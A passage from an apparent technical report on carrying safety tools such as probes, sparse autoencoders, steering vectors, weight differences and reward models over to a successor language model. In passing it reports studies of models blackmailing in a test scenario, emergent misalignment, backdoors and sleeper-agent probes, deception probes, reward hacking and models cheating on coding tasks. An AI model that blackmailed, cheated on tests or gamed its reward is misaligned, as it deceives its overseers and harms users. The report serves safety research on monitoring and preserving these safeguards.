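| School science (ARC) | 79.2 | 82.9 | 83.8 | 82.4 |
| Graduate science (GPQA) | 21.9 | 32.6 | 31.3 | 31.5 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 66.8 | 65.1 | 72.9 | 64.9 |

The transfer clearly worked, but the resulting model scores much like the old chat model except on instruction following, and far below the new chat model on competition maths. By analogy, a lab that moved its safety training this way might get the old safety behaviour without later improvements. These tests measure capabilities, so they don't show whether refusals carried over.

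The result also bears on whether Llama 3.1 descends from Llama 3.0, which the similarity of their activations couldn't settle. A weight difference is only meaningful if the two models share the same coordinates and the same order of neurons within each layer. Between two separately pretrained models, it would be little better than noise, so shared ancestry is by far the most likely explanation.

Shared ancestry isn't enough for a weight difference to transfer, though. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned five pretraining checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B on maths and transferred the resulting weight differences between them. The last checkpoint scored 65.5% on school maths without fine-tuning. Adding the difference from the checkpoint just before it raised the score to 77.1%, slightly above the 75.5% from fine-tuning it directly. Adding the difference from the earliest checkpoint cut the score to 19.6%.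 They conclude that for transfer to work, the models must be close enough that blending their weights also works well. Persona vectors survived a much longer stretch of pretraining, perhaps because they depend on one direction and not on every weight.

A failed transfer can still be a useful starting point for fine-tuning. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned the model that had dropped to 19.6%, and it reached 78.6%, about 3 points higher than the plain checkpoint reached after the same fine-tuning.

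### Grafting

Grafting moves a weight difference the other way, from a base model to its post-trained version. In *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto* (October 2026), Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues fine-tuned base models on synthetic documents that gave them new beliefs or values, then added the resulting weight changes to the post-trained versions. They wanted to test the effect of changing the earlier training data without repeating the post-training.

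In the OLMo-3-32B lineage, a weight difference trained before any post-training lasted through to the final chat model. Nutter and colleagues trained an adapter at that early stage on documents about a model with a hidden concern for animal welfare, then added it to every later checkpoint they tested. On the final chat model, the behaviour scored 42 out of 100, compared with 57 when they trained that model directly. They also measured how consistently the model chose between pairs of options. It scored 61 without an adapter and 63 with the early adapter, but only 32 to 44 with adapters trained at later stages.

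They also tried a safety intervention on a 120-billion-parameter Nemotron model, using weights that other researchers had trained on documents describing good values. The test scenario gives the model a chance to blackmail someone.

| Model | Blackmail rate after supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| No values documents | 37% | 45% |
| Values documents before post-training | 31.5% | 32.5% |
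| Values documents grafted on afterwards | 1.2% | 0.2% |

This is the strongest evidence here for reusing a safety intervention, because post-training eroded most of the benefit and grafting restored it. Nutter and colleagues didn't train the grafted model further, so the restored benefit might erode too. The graft also reduced the consistency of the model's preferences from 62 to 54 after supervised fine-tuning.

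In another experiment, the effect of a transferred weight difference depended heavily on the strength at which it was applied. Nutter and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B's base model on bad medical advice, which can cause broader misalignment, and added the resulting weight difference to the chat model. At the original strength, 0.13% of answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, which alone would have suggested that nothing had carried over. At three times the strength, the rate was 15.8%, about the same as when the chat model was trained directly.

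None of this work tests a successor from a new pretraining run. *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (2025) realigns weight differences before moving them, and *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) maps steering vectors from small models to larger ones. The next section covers transfer to separately pretrained successors.

### Checking a reused intervention

The team should first measure the successor without the intervention, because training may have changed the behaviour anyway. In Glass and colleagues' experiment, reinforcement learning shortened the average answer of unsteered models from 108 tokens to 96. Steered models averaged 59 tokens after the same training, so the estimated effect of steering is 37 tokens, not the 49 obtained by comparing with the average before training.

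The next step is to try several layers and strengths. The same vector is a weaker push in a model with larger activations, so Moskvoretskii and colleagues scale it to the model they are steering:

h + cμv/‖v‖.

Here μ is the average length of that model's activations at the chosen layer, and c is the length of the push as a fraction of μ. With c = 0.1, the push has length 5 if the activations' average length is 50, and 8 if it is 80. This gives a sensible starting point, but the later layers may still respond differently, so the team has to measure the effect. Zeng and colleagues estimate that a full search can take around 10 GPU-hours per trait. The team should choose the settings on one set of prompts and report results on another.

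Trying unrelated vectors of the same length also helps. If one works equally well, the team's vector is disturbing the model in general rather than steering the specific behaviour. In Shih and colleagues' tests, the Llama model responded mainly to the intended direction, but the Qwen model also responded to several others.

The team should test separately for side effects at the final settings, even if the vector has nothing to do with refusal. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) examines how vectors for traits such as openness can change how often jailbreak attacks succeed. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) measures false refusals on both ordinary instructions and XSTest, whose safe prompts sound dangerous. Chhabra and colleagues reported false refusals only on ordinary instructions, so their edit might look worse on XSTest. The team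 should also rerun its capability tests and its attacks.

The prompts used to make a steering vector are text, so the team can make a new vector on the successor with little compute and compare it with the old one. Remaking a weight difference takes more compute because the team has to repeat the fine-tuning. If the new base model was trained further from the old one, the old difference is worth trying first. If the result falls short, the team can use the merged weights as a starting point for more training.

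## Moving these tools to a model trained from scratch

A new pretraining run starts from fresh random weights, so the successor develops its own coordinate system, and a probe copied from the old model should be useless. Bakker and Louizos tested this with Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which come from different companies but have the same number of layers and the same activation width, so each model's probes run unchanged on the other. The probes predicted which option the model would choose in a multiple-choice question, or which option was correct. Their AUC averaged 0.97 on their own model and 0.48 on the other. Individual results on the other model ranged from 0.20 to 0.70, about what a random direction would give. *CHORD* (2026) reports the same failure for hallucination detectors moved between three models with about 8 billion parameters each.

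Probes, SAEs and steering vectors therefore need some form of translation to work on a successor trained from scratch. The evidence comes from open models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. Many of the model pairs are different sizes from one developer's series, which probably makes transfer easier because they share much of their training data. None of the studies tests successive generations of a large commercial model.

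### What separately trained models might share

The Platonic Representation Hypothesis (Huh et al., 2024) proposes that models organise information more similarly as they become more capable. If one model's activations for two questions about poison are close together and far from its activation for a question about cooking, the same should be true in another capable model. The hypothesis concerns the distances between activations, so it doesn't require the models to share coordinates. In the quarter-turn example from the first section, every activation changed, but the harmful and benign prompts were 4.2 units apart in both models.

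Bakker and Louizos found some direct support for this. They took different models' activations on the same prompts, hid which prompt each activation came from, and tried to match the activations across models using only the distances between them. They matched 20.7% correctly, compared with 0.16% by chance.

Even if the hypothesis is true, it doesn't guarantee that a safety team's tools will work on the successor. A narrow property, such as the presence of a phone number, may affect the distances so little that two models could have similar distances overall and still represent that property differently. Similar distances also don't imply that a threshold will carry over, or that the successor's later layers will respond to a steering vector as the old model's did. Two models could also differ in a behaviour that comes mostly from post-training, however similar their pretraining was.

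### Stitching

Stitching means learning a map from one model's activations to another's. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, did this for pairs of models from the same series. They ran the same web text through a small model and a larger one, and recorded the activations a and b for each token at one layer of each. They then trained two maps together:

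Up(a) = Ua + u,

Down(b) = Db + d.

U and D are matrices, and u and d are fixed offsets. The maps resemble the realignment map used after a fine-tune, but they can connect activations of different widths. Training minimises

‖Up(a) − b‖² + ‖Down(b) − a‖² + α‖Down(Up(a)) − a‖² + α‖Up(Down(b)) − b‖².

The first two terms push each map's output towards the other model's real activation. The last two penalise the maps if converting an activation to the other model's space and back doesn't return the original. The researchers weighted all four terms equally (α = 1).

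To use an old SAE on the larger model, one can map the activation down, run the SAE, and map the reconstruction back up. Each map is just a matrix and an offset, so these three steps reduce to a single new SAE. In the notation of the SAE section, its parts are

W_enc′ = W_enc D,  b_enc′ = W_enc d + b_enc,

W_dec′ = U W_dec,  b_dec′ = U b_dec + u.

The new SAE has the same number of features as the old one, in the same order, so each old label has an obvious place to go. The reconstructions were much worse, however:

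| SAE moved from → to | Variance unexplained, before | After | Loss added, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M → 160M | 17% | 52% | 0.36 | 2.16 |
| GPT-2 small → medium | 11% | 39% | 0.08 | 0.96 |
| Gemma 2 2B → 9B | 21% | 42% | 0.50 | 0.85 |

Part of the loss is unavoidable because Gemma 2 2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions and the 9B model's have 3,584. The SAE moved from the smaller model can therefore read and write in at most 2,304 of the larger model's dimensions.

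A moved SAE is more useful as a starting point for training. On Pythia-160M, it reached about 90% of variance explained with 30 to 50% less compute than one trained from random weights. Training the maps took about 1% of the compute of a full SAE run, not counting the compute needed to produce the activations. The features also changed direction less during training than randomly initialised ones, so the old labels might be reasonable first guesses. These savings were measured on very small models, and the new SAE tended to inherit features that never activate.

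Probes survive the move better, perhaps because each one needs only a single direction. A probe from Pythia-70M was about as accurate on the 160M model's mapped activations as a probe trained on the 160M model itself. Sets of SAE features worked as probes on most of the eight datasets, but the researchers had to retrain the probes for the datasets about programming languages and human languages. *Hidden in Memory* (2026), which studies attacks that poison the stored memory of AI agents, moved detection probes between models with different architectures. With Procrustes maps, the AUC was between 0.74 and 0.85 for almost all pairs of models. Alignment based on shared principal components gave AUCs between 0.48 and 0.54, so the choice of map matters.

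Chen, Merullo and colleagues also moved steering vectors that make Gemma 2 answer in a particular language. The German vector moved from the 2B model to the 9B model produced German in 83% of answers, compared with 85% for a vector made on the 9B model. For Greek, the figures were 4% and 87%. Of the 20 languages, six exceeded 50% with the moved vector and eleven stayed at 1% or below. Vectors made on the 9B model didn't always work well either. For French, the moved vector reached 69% and the one made on the 9B model only 9%.

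Languages that are common in web text tended to transfer better, presumably because the maps were trained on web text. Vectors for following formatting instructions transferred poorly between the chat versions, and the researchers suspect this was because the maps' training data lacked the special tokens that mark turns in a conversation. A safety team should therefore fit its maps on conversations in the successor's chat format and include plenty of text on the topics its tools monitor.

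### Moving safety interventions

In *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025) fit a map between two models without running any text through either. Each token has an unembedding vector, a direction that makes the model more likely to produce that token. They took these vectors for 100,000 tokens that both models share and found the matrix A that best converts the first model's vectors into the second's. They then steered the second model by adding αAv to its activations, where v is the first model's steering vector and α sets the strength.

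Transferred steering worked about as well as native steering in most of Lee and colleagues' tests, which covered behaviours such as refusal and sycophancy in Llama 3 and toxic language in GPT-2. The Llama tests used multiple-choice questions, which are easier to steer than free conversation. The method needs a shared vocabulary, so they only tried it within a model family. Some of the Llama results may not count as transfer between lineages, since Llama 3.2-3B descends from Llama 3.1-8B.

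In *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models*, Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues used learned maps to move two safety interventions, one for refusing harmful prompts and one for removing backdoors, which are hidden behaviours switched on by a particular trigger in the prompt. In experiments with Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, they report that the moved vectors changed the outputs predictably and that interventions from a small model could be used in a larger one.

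A moved vector can change behaviour without acting on the intended property, though. *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026) studies four models fine-tuned on insecure code. Subtracting a model's own misalignment direction reduced the bad behaviour by 21 to 51 percentage points, and the effect was specific to that direction. Directions mapped from the other models also changed behaviour, but their effect was not specific, and some pairs of models transferred much better than others.

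The most ambitious test, *Do Models Share Safety Representations?* (Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues, June 2026), moved safety directions from language models to image generators. The researchers took 1,000 pairs of similar image descriptions, one safe and one unsafe, and averaged the difference between a language model's activations on the two. They then mapped the result into the part of the generator that processes the prompt. They fitted the map on 27,000 harmless texts, so they needed no unsafe data on the generator's side. The table shows how often the generators produced unsafe images on 4,703 risky prompts.

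| Direction added | Flux1-Schnell | Flux1-Dev | Qwen-Image | Z-Image-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7% | 28.6% | 38.4% | 30.4% |
| Random | 28.1% | 29.9% | 22.2% | 17.1% |
| Made on the generator itself | 8.5% | 9.6% | 16.3% | 9.1% |
| From Llama 3.1, ridge map | 11.0% | 12.4% | 17.1% | 10.5% |
| From Llama 3.1, rotation only | 3.8% | 3.5% | 8.7% | 0.2% |

On the two Flux models, a random direction had almost no effect and the mapped direction worked nearly as well as a native one, which is good evidence that the direction carried over. On the other two, even a random direction cut unsafe images by more than 40%, so some of the apparent safety came from disrupting the generator. The rotation map's 0.2% on Z-Image-Turbo came with a large loss of image quality. Moving from text to images is also a smaller change than it sounds, because the steered component is a text encoder, which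 in two of the generators is a Qwen model.

### Anchored probes

Bakker and Louizos avoid fitting a map altogether. Their anchored probes, mentioned earlier as a way to make updates easier, work from the angles between an input x and the anchor prompts a₁ to a_k:

R(x) = [θ(g(x), g(a₁)), …, θ(g(x), g(a_k))],

θ(u, v) = arccos(u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖)).

Here g(x) is one long list of the activations from every layer. Two models may produce lists of different lengths, but R(x) always has k numbers, where k was 300 or 600 in these experiments. Because the list includes every layer, nobody has to work out which layer of the successor corresponds to the old probe's layer.

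Suppose the harmful prompt is at (3, 1) and the two anchors are at (1, 0) and (0, 1). The angles between the prompt and the anchors are 18 and 72 degrees. In the rotated model, the prompt is at (−1, 3) and the anchors are at (0, 1) and (−1, 0). The angles are the same, so the probe gives the same score in both models.

Bakker and Louizos tried this with six models of 3 to 8 billion parameters for most tasks, and four models of 4 to 12 billion for MATH. The table shows AUCs. For the "average" column, they applied every other model's probe to each model in turn and averaged the results. For the last column, they picked the probe that did best on the other models, without using labels from the model it was applied to.

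| Dataset | Property | Own probe | Other models' probes, average | Selected probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | correct option | 0.962 | 0.959 | 0.962 |
| TruthfulQA | correct option | 0.891 | 0.725 | 0.731 |
| MATH | solution will be correct | 0.818 | 0.752 | 0.780 |
| BeaverTails | unsafe answer | 0.949 | 0.811 | 0.864 |
| Toxic-chat | unsafe answer | 0.875 | 0.816 | 0.836 |

The strong MMLU result may partly reflect easy questions. The signal for which option a model is about to choose transfers almost perfectly between models, and on MMLU the models chose correctly 87% of the time. A probe that detected only the model's choice would therefore have an AUC of about 0.87. On TruthfulQA, where the models were right 69% of the time, its AUC would be about 0.69, not far below the 0.725 the moved probes achieved. This would also explain why the moved probes did better on models that answered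 more questions correctly.

The two safety tests are more relevant. For each, the models answered 1,000 prompts, and another model, Llama Guard, labelled the answers as safe or unsafe. The moved probes clearly did better than chance, but their detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate fell more than the AUC suggests. At a false-positive rate of 10%, a model's own anchored probe caught 82% of unsafe answers on BeaverTails, and the other models' probes caught 55% on average (64% for the selected probe). On Toxic-chat, the figures were 66%, 48% and 53%. A deployed monitor would need a much lower false-positive rate, at which the loss could well be larger.

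Anchored probes can also hold up well after ordinary updates. Bakker and Louizos fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on 256 or 512 refusal examples. An anchored probe that combined six layers lost 3 to 4 points of AUC on the 3-billion-parameter model and about 1 point or less on the 7-billion one, while ordinary probes lost 5 to 10. But on the 7-billion model, anchored probes that used a single layer lost 6.5 to 13 points, more than the ordinary ones, so combining layers may have helped more than the angles did. Rerunning the anchors through the fine-tuned model didn't reliably help, so a team can try keeping the old anchor activations after a fine-tune, though it has to replace them after a new pretraining run.

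### How an average can hide a failed transfer

The TruthfulQA average of 0.725 combines very different results. Probes moved to Llama-3.2-3B had an average AUC of 0.46, which is no better than guessing, while those moved to the other five models averaged about 0.78. A probe trained on Llama-3.2-3B itself worked well, so the model did contain the information, but the other models' probes couldn't extract it. A team moving its probes to a single successor can't tell from the average whether they will work on that model.

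Even if one probe transfers well to a new model, another may not. Bakker and Louizos moved their probes to GPT-OSS-20B, a model outside the original group. The multiple-choice probes had an average AUC of 0.94. The MATH probe had an AUC of 0.52, compared with 0.79 for one trained on GPT-OSS-20B. The safety probes had AUCs of 0.58 on BeaverTails and 0.67 on Toxic-chat, compared with 0.85 and 0.73 for probes trained on GPT-OSS-20B. A team that tested only the multiple-choice probe might have wrongly concluded that its safety monitor had transferred too.

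Transfer also worked better from a small model to a large one than the reverse in the Llama 3 family. A probe moved from a 1-billion-parameter model to a 70-billion one had an AUC of 0.95 on MMLU, compared with 0.96 for the larger model's own probe. Moving a probe from the larger model to the smaller one gave an AUC of 0.51, which is about chance. A lab that replaces its model with a smaller one should therefore expect more trouble than a lab that moves to a larger one.

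*Rift* (2026) reports that a deception probe works across model families, although its best-controlled evidence is for transfer between languages. Probes for deception and hidden backdoors are also limited because researchers usually have to create the bad behaviour themselves. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) reports using a direction from one implanted backdoor against others. This cut the success of a jailbreak backdoor by 80% but had little effect on two backdoors that changed the sentiment of answers. Anthropic cautioned in 2024 that its probes for backdoored "sleeper agents" may have worked partly because of how the researchers had inserted the backdoor. A probe that detects an implanted backdoor in the successor may therefore still miss deception that arises in ordinary training.

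### Labelled checks on the successor

A tool moved to the successor still needs to be tested there with labels for the property itself, even if the two models' activations fit well or the tool has worked on other models. The old labels still apply for a probe on the user's request, so refitting the probe usually makes more sense than moving it.

Moving a probe is more attractive when the probe classifies the model's answers, because checking it can take fewer labels than training a new one. With 50 safe and 50 unsafe answers, the team could estimate an AUC of 0.85 to within about 0.08. That is enough to rule out a probe that performs no better than chance, but not to measure false positives at a 1% threshold.

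Finding 50 unsafe answers could still take a lot of labelling. On BeaverTails, the three newer models that Bakker and Louizos tested gave unsafe answers only 1 to 5% of the time, so a team would have to label 1,000 to 5,000 randomly chosen answers. Labelling only the answers that the moved probe or a text classifier scores highest would take less work, but it would miss the unsafe answers that neither detects. A random sample, or a set of attacks designed without the probe, gives a fairer test.

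A moved probe also needs a new threshold, and a moved steering vector needs the same checks as one reused after a fine-tune.

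## Reward models, preference data and rubrics

If the hypothesis in the first section is right, a reward model should become less reliable as the successor's answers move away from the old model's. Most of the evidence covers models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, either a single policy changing during training or different post-trained versions of one base model. None of the experiments below tests a reward model across successive generations of a commercial assistant.

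### Fitting a reward model to comparisons

To collect training data, a lab samples two answers to the same prompt and asks a person which is better. The reward model R gives each answer a score, and the Bradley-Terry model turns the gap between the scores into a probability:

P(a₁ preferred to a₀) = σ(R(s, a₁) − R(s, a₀)), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

Here s is the prompt. Training minimises the average of

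−log σ(R(s, a_w) − R(s, a_l)),

where a_w is the answer the person preferred and a_l is the other one. If the preferred answer scores 1 point higher, the predicted probability is 73% and the loss is 0.31. If it scores 1 point lower, the probability is 27% and the loss is 1.31.

The reward model's training loss depends only on the gap between the scores of answers to the same prompt, so adding 5 to all of those scores leaves the loss unchanged. A score of 7 therefore has no fixed meaning. A team that filters training data by keeping every answer above a certain score has the same threshold problem as a team that uses a probe.

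To train the policy, the lab maximises the reward minus a penalty. The penalty is β times the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from a reference model, normally the policy at the start of reinforcement learning. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) explains that the penalty keeps the policy close to the answers on which the reward model is accurate. This works if the reference model wrote the answers that people compared. If a lab reuses an old reward model and takes the successor as the reference, the penalty keeps the policy close to the successor's answers, which the reward model may never have been trained on.

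### Why the scores depend on the old answers

A reward model is an approximation that fits best where it has the most training comparisons. Adding comparisons of the old model's answers improves the fit to those answers, but the reward model that fits them best may not be the one that best fits the successor's answers. Ackermann and colleagues show that this gap can remain even with unlimited data.

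A further reason is that a single score summarises how an answer compares with the other answers in the data (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024, *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*). Suppose people prefer short answers to medium ones 60% of the time, medium to long 60% of the time, and long to short 60% of the time. (A group can have such a cycle even if each member is consistent.) If the old model wrote mostly medium answers, nearly all the comparisons between different lengths are short against medium or medium against long, so the reward model ranks short first and long last. A successor that writes only short and long answers is then rewarded for the short ones, although people prefer the long ones.

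A preference model takes both answers as input and predicts which one people would choose, so it can represent all three preferences in the cycle. Munos and colleagues argue that it therefore hardly depends on which policy generated the answers. That holds if there is plenty of data on every kind of pair, but a real preference model still has to extrapolate to answers unlike any in its training data.

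### How a new policy finds the errors

Suppose the old model's answers to medical questions were 100 to 300 words long, and people preferred the longer ones because they contained more of the necessary warnings. The reward model may learn simply that longer is better. The failure could then go like this:

1. The successor writes answers of 400 to 600 words, with all the warnings and some padding.
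2. The reward model scores them above anything the old model wrote, which the team could easily mistake for an improvement.
3. Reinforcement learning favours the highest-scoring answers, which are the longest, so the policy learns to write still longer ones.
4. The average reward keeps rising while users like the answers less.

Training against the reward model is riskier than measuring with it. If the reward model overrates 1 answer in 100, a random sample will barely show the problem, but a policy trained on its scores can learn to give mostly that kind of answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) states more generally that accurate predictions on the original answers don't guarantee good behaviour on the answers the optimised policy produces.

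*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) reproduces a result from an early Atari experiment in which Ibarz and colleagues actually replaced the agent. They froze the fully trained reward model from their best run and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The new agent's score from the reward model kept rising while its score in the game collapsed. Because people were no longer giving feedback, they could not correct the loopholes that the agent found. A lab replacing a language model might see a milder version of this, because a language model starts from sensible answers, whereas an agent trained from scratch has to try a lot of strange behaviour.

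*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a test by Levine and colleagues of a reward model that was 72.3% accurate on familiar data. Replacing some words in the answers with random ones cut its accuracy to 65.7%, while translating the prompts into other languages cut it only to 70.3%. Random words are a crude substitute for a new model's style, but the result suggests that changes in the answers reduce accuracy more than changes in the prompts.

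### Reweighting the old comparisons

Ackermann and colleagues propose a repair that needs no new answers or labels. They refit the reward model on the old comparisons but give more weight to those that the new policy would be more likely to produce. The weight of a comparison is

w = [π_new(a_w|s) · π_new(a_l|s)] / [π_old(a_w|s) · π_old(a_l|s)],

where π(a|s) is the probability that a model gives answer a to prompt s.

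Suppose 80% of the old model's answers were short and 20% were long, while 40% of the new policy's answers are short and 60% are long. Each short answer contributes a factor of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, and each long one a factor of 0.6/0.2 = 3.

| Pair | Share of stored comparisons | Weight | Share after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two short answers | 64% | 0.25 | 16% |
| One of each | 32% | 1.5 | 48% |
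| Two long answers | 4% | 9 | 36% |

The last column is exactly the mix that the new policy would produce. But if the team has 1,000 comparisons, 40 of them carry 36% of the weight, so a few bad labels among them could seriously distort the results. By the usual formula for effective sample size, the weighted set is equivalent to about 250 equally weighted comparisons.

The weights are far more extreme for real answers, because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If the new policy makes each of 100 tokens 5% more likely, the factor for that answer is about 130, and a pair of such answers has a weight of about 17,000. Ackermann and colleagues therefore raise the weights to a small power, 0.001 in their main language experiments. This turns 17,000 into 1.01, which keeps training stable but removes most of the correction.

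They tested the method using a strong reward model instead of people to label the comparisons and judge the final policy. After every 100,000 training samples, they refitted the policy's reward model with new weights and made the current policy the new reference for the KL penalty. For a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, the share of summaries that beat a reference summary rose from 63% with ordinary reinforcement learning to 74% with two refits. It rose from 81% to 90% for a small Qwen2.5 model and from 65% to 80% for a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model. On a chatbot task, the gains were only about 3 points.

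Much of this improvement comes from moving the KL reference rather than from the reward model. In a single run on the small Pythia model, ordinary training scored 59.6% and the full method 71.7%. Moving the KL reference while keeping the old reward model gave 67.5%, about two thirds of the gain. The remaining 4 points are modest evidence for reweighting, because results varied by 2 or 3 points across random seeds.

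Reweighting also has limits when the lab replaces the whole model. It requires the probability the old model assigned to each stored answer, so the lab has to save those probabilities with the data or keep the old model's weights. In the experiments, the new policy was the old one after more training, and a separately pretrained successor would probably produce even more extreme importance weights. And if the old model never wrote a certain kind of answer, reweighting its answers can't show what people think of that kind.

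### Fresh comparisons and unlabelled answers

The direct solution is to have people compare the successor's own answers. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *MetaRM*, note that the developers of Llama 2 did this in rounds, fine-tuning the reward model each time, but they object that it takes a lot of time and money. Their alternative uses the new policy's answers without labels. At each training step, they:

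1. sample several answers to the same prompt from the current policy;
2. adjust a copy of the reward model so that it spreads those answers' scores further apart;
3. compute the usual loss of the adjusted copy on the old, labelled comparisons;
4. update the original reward model with the resulting gradient.

This favours old comparisons that also help tell the new answers apart. On a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, human judges preferred the method's answers to those from ordinary reinforcement learning in 54 to 67% of comparisons, and the ordinary answers in 5 to 27%. Dou and colleagues used their best round for this comparison, which may overstate the method's advantage. On every task, performance declined after the third or fourth round.

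This idea can fail because scores can be far apart but in the wrong order. For instance, a reward model could separate the new answers by length, and the unlabelled data would not reveal the error. Giving the new answers synthetic labels is no safer. Ackermann and colleagues tried a method of that kind, and it did worse than ordinary training in three of four tests.

How well unlabelled data can adapt a reward model seems to depend on the kind of change. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) trained a 2-billion-parameter reward model to represent labelled and unlabelled text in the same way, so that preferences learned from the labelled text might apply to the unlabelled text. When the change was from English to Korean, Thai and Chinese, average accuracy rose from 62% to 66%, close to what labels in those languages would have achieved. When it was from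 short arguments to full student essays, the rank correlation with human marks rose only from 0.51 to 0.56, compared with 0.86 using labelled essays. A successor that writes longer and more sophisticated answers is probably more like the second case, so it would be hard to adapt the reward model without labelling some of those answers.

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) proposes giving the reward model the policy's internal activations as well as its text, so that the reward model can adapt as the policy changes. This may help within one training run. But the reward model would then depend, as a probe does, on how that particular policy represents information in its activations, so we should expect it to stop working when the successor comes from a new pretraining run.

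### Does the reward model need to share the policy's base?

The best evidence on this comes from *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 1,865 prompts covering factual accuracy, precise instructions, maths, safety, relevance, and questions with several right answers. In most of the benchmark, the reward model has to pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%. About 70% of the prompts are previously unreleased questions from real users.

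They then checked whether benchmark scores predict how useful a reward model is. In one test, 113 reward models each picked the best of 16 answers to questions from seven standard test sets. Benchmark scores predicted the results well, with a correlation of 0.87. In the other test, they used 17 reward models to train the same policy, an 8-billion-parameter model called Tulu 3 SFT, which averaged 54.1 on nine tests before training. The table leaves out three reward models they had deliberately made bad.

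| Reward model built from | Comparisons used | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 score | Policy after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 | Tulu's, with or without Skywork's | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Tulu 3 | Skywork's only | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | Tulu's, with or without Skywork's | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

The reward models built from Llama 3.1 Instruct were the best at picking answers but the worst at training the policy. One of the deliberately bad Tulu reward models, with a benchmark score of 42, trained the policy as well as the best of them. Changing the strength of the KL penalty did not eliminate the difference.

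Malik and colleagues conclude that the reward model and the policy should have the same lineage, but they use "lineage" more narrowly than this report does. Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct both descend from the Llama 3.1 8B base model, so different post-training was enough to cause the problem. This fits the hypothesis that a shared pretraining run does little to keep a reward model usable when the policy changes. A lab that redoes post-training from the same base model should therefore be wary of reusing its old reward model. Further training of the same model may matter less, since reward models built from a later stage of Tulu 3 worked about as well as those built from the policy's own stage.

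Only three reward models came from Llama 3.1 Instruct, and the experiment doesn't establish why they failed. They may have failed partly because reward models slightly favour answers from their own model family, which Malik and colleagues found by comparing scores for eight models' answers to 977 prompts. Malik and colleagues tested only reward models that used the same tokenizer as the policy, so the results don't cover a reward model from a separate pretraining run.

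Other teams, including Qwen's in the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), have also found that a reward model's benchmark scores on fixed answers are a poor guide to the quality of the policy it trains. Liu and colleagues cite work by Razin and colleagues on one possible cause: an accurate reward model can still train a policy slowly if it gives all of that policy's answers similar scores.

Malik and colleagues advise developers to reuse the training recipe of a good reward model rather than the trained model. A lab replacing its assistant would therefore train a new reward model from the successor's weights, using the old comparisons and some new ones.

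### What to keep and what to remake

| Part | What ties it to the old model | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | chosen for the old model's uses and abilities | keep, and add new uses |
| Comparisons | mostly cover answers from older models | keep, and add the successor's answers |
| Trained reward model | starting weights, answers seen in training | usually retrain |
| Rubric or specification | anticipates the old model's mistakes | keep, revise, and use it to make new labels |

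Preference comparisons carry over well to new models, judging by benchmark accuracy. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from Tulu 3, Llama 3.1 Instruct and Qwen2.5 Instruct on the same two collections of comparisons, and the best from each scored 68, 73 and 73 respectively. Qwen2.5 comes from a different pretraining run than the other two, so the data was useful across lineages. For all three, using both collections worked better than using either alone, which is a reason to keep old data.

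Generating the data can also take much more compute than training the reward model. Liu and colleagues describe a reward model for individual reasoning steps whose developers used about 2,457 GPU-hours to generate the data and 120 to train the model. The team should check what this type of reward model's labels mean. A label that marks a step as correct applies whichever model wrote the step, but one that estimates how likely the step is to lead to the right answer may depend on the ability of the model that finished the solution, so it could be wrong for a stronger successor.

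Prompts are the easiest part to keep, but they should match the ones used to train the policy. The Tulu reward models trained only on Skywork's comparisons did worse than the others in the table of training results above, and Malik and colleagues attribute this to the difference in prompts.

A rubric lets the team make new labels when the old answers are no longer representative. A person or a language model grades the successor's answers against the rubric's criteria, and the grades become new comparisons. Malik and colleagues built the safety part of their benchmark in a similar way. They took rubrics from an earlier project, removed categories that people disagree on, had GPT-4o grade answers from a new set of models, and checked every example by hand.

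Better models also tend to be better at marking answers. When Liu and colleagues asked several models whether solutions to maths problems were correct, accuracy ranged from 57% for a 1.5-billion-parameter distilled Qwen model to 87% for OpenAI's o3. A lab could get better labels from the same rubric as its models improve. But a new model may also apply the rubric differently, so the team should have it re-mark some old answers and look at the labels that change.

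Rubrics can also become outdated. If one criterion is "tells the user to see a doctor" and the successor always does so, every answer gets the same mark on that criterion, which then no longer provides a training signal. EvoRubrics, a method from Liu and colleagues, trains the model that writes the rubrics alongside the policy so that the criteria remain useful.

The most general documents last longest. Anthropic's constitution for Claude and OpenAI's Model Spec were each written to describe how a series of models should behave. A lab can keep such a document and remake the example answers and comparisons for each successor, but a published document doesn't show how much of the training data the lab has remade.

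Keeping the document also doesn't guarantee the same effect. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) reports experiments on two models that had been trained to follow written rules or values and were then rewarded for cheating on coding tasks. On one test, the models cheated in 26% and 24% of cases when this later training also included reinforcement learning based on a constitution, and both cheated in 37% when it included ordinary chat instead. On another test, the models cheated at least as much with the constitution-based training as with ordinary chat.

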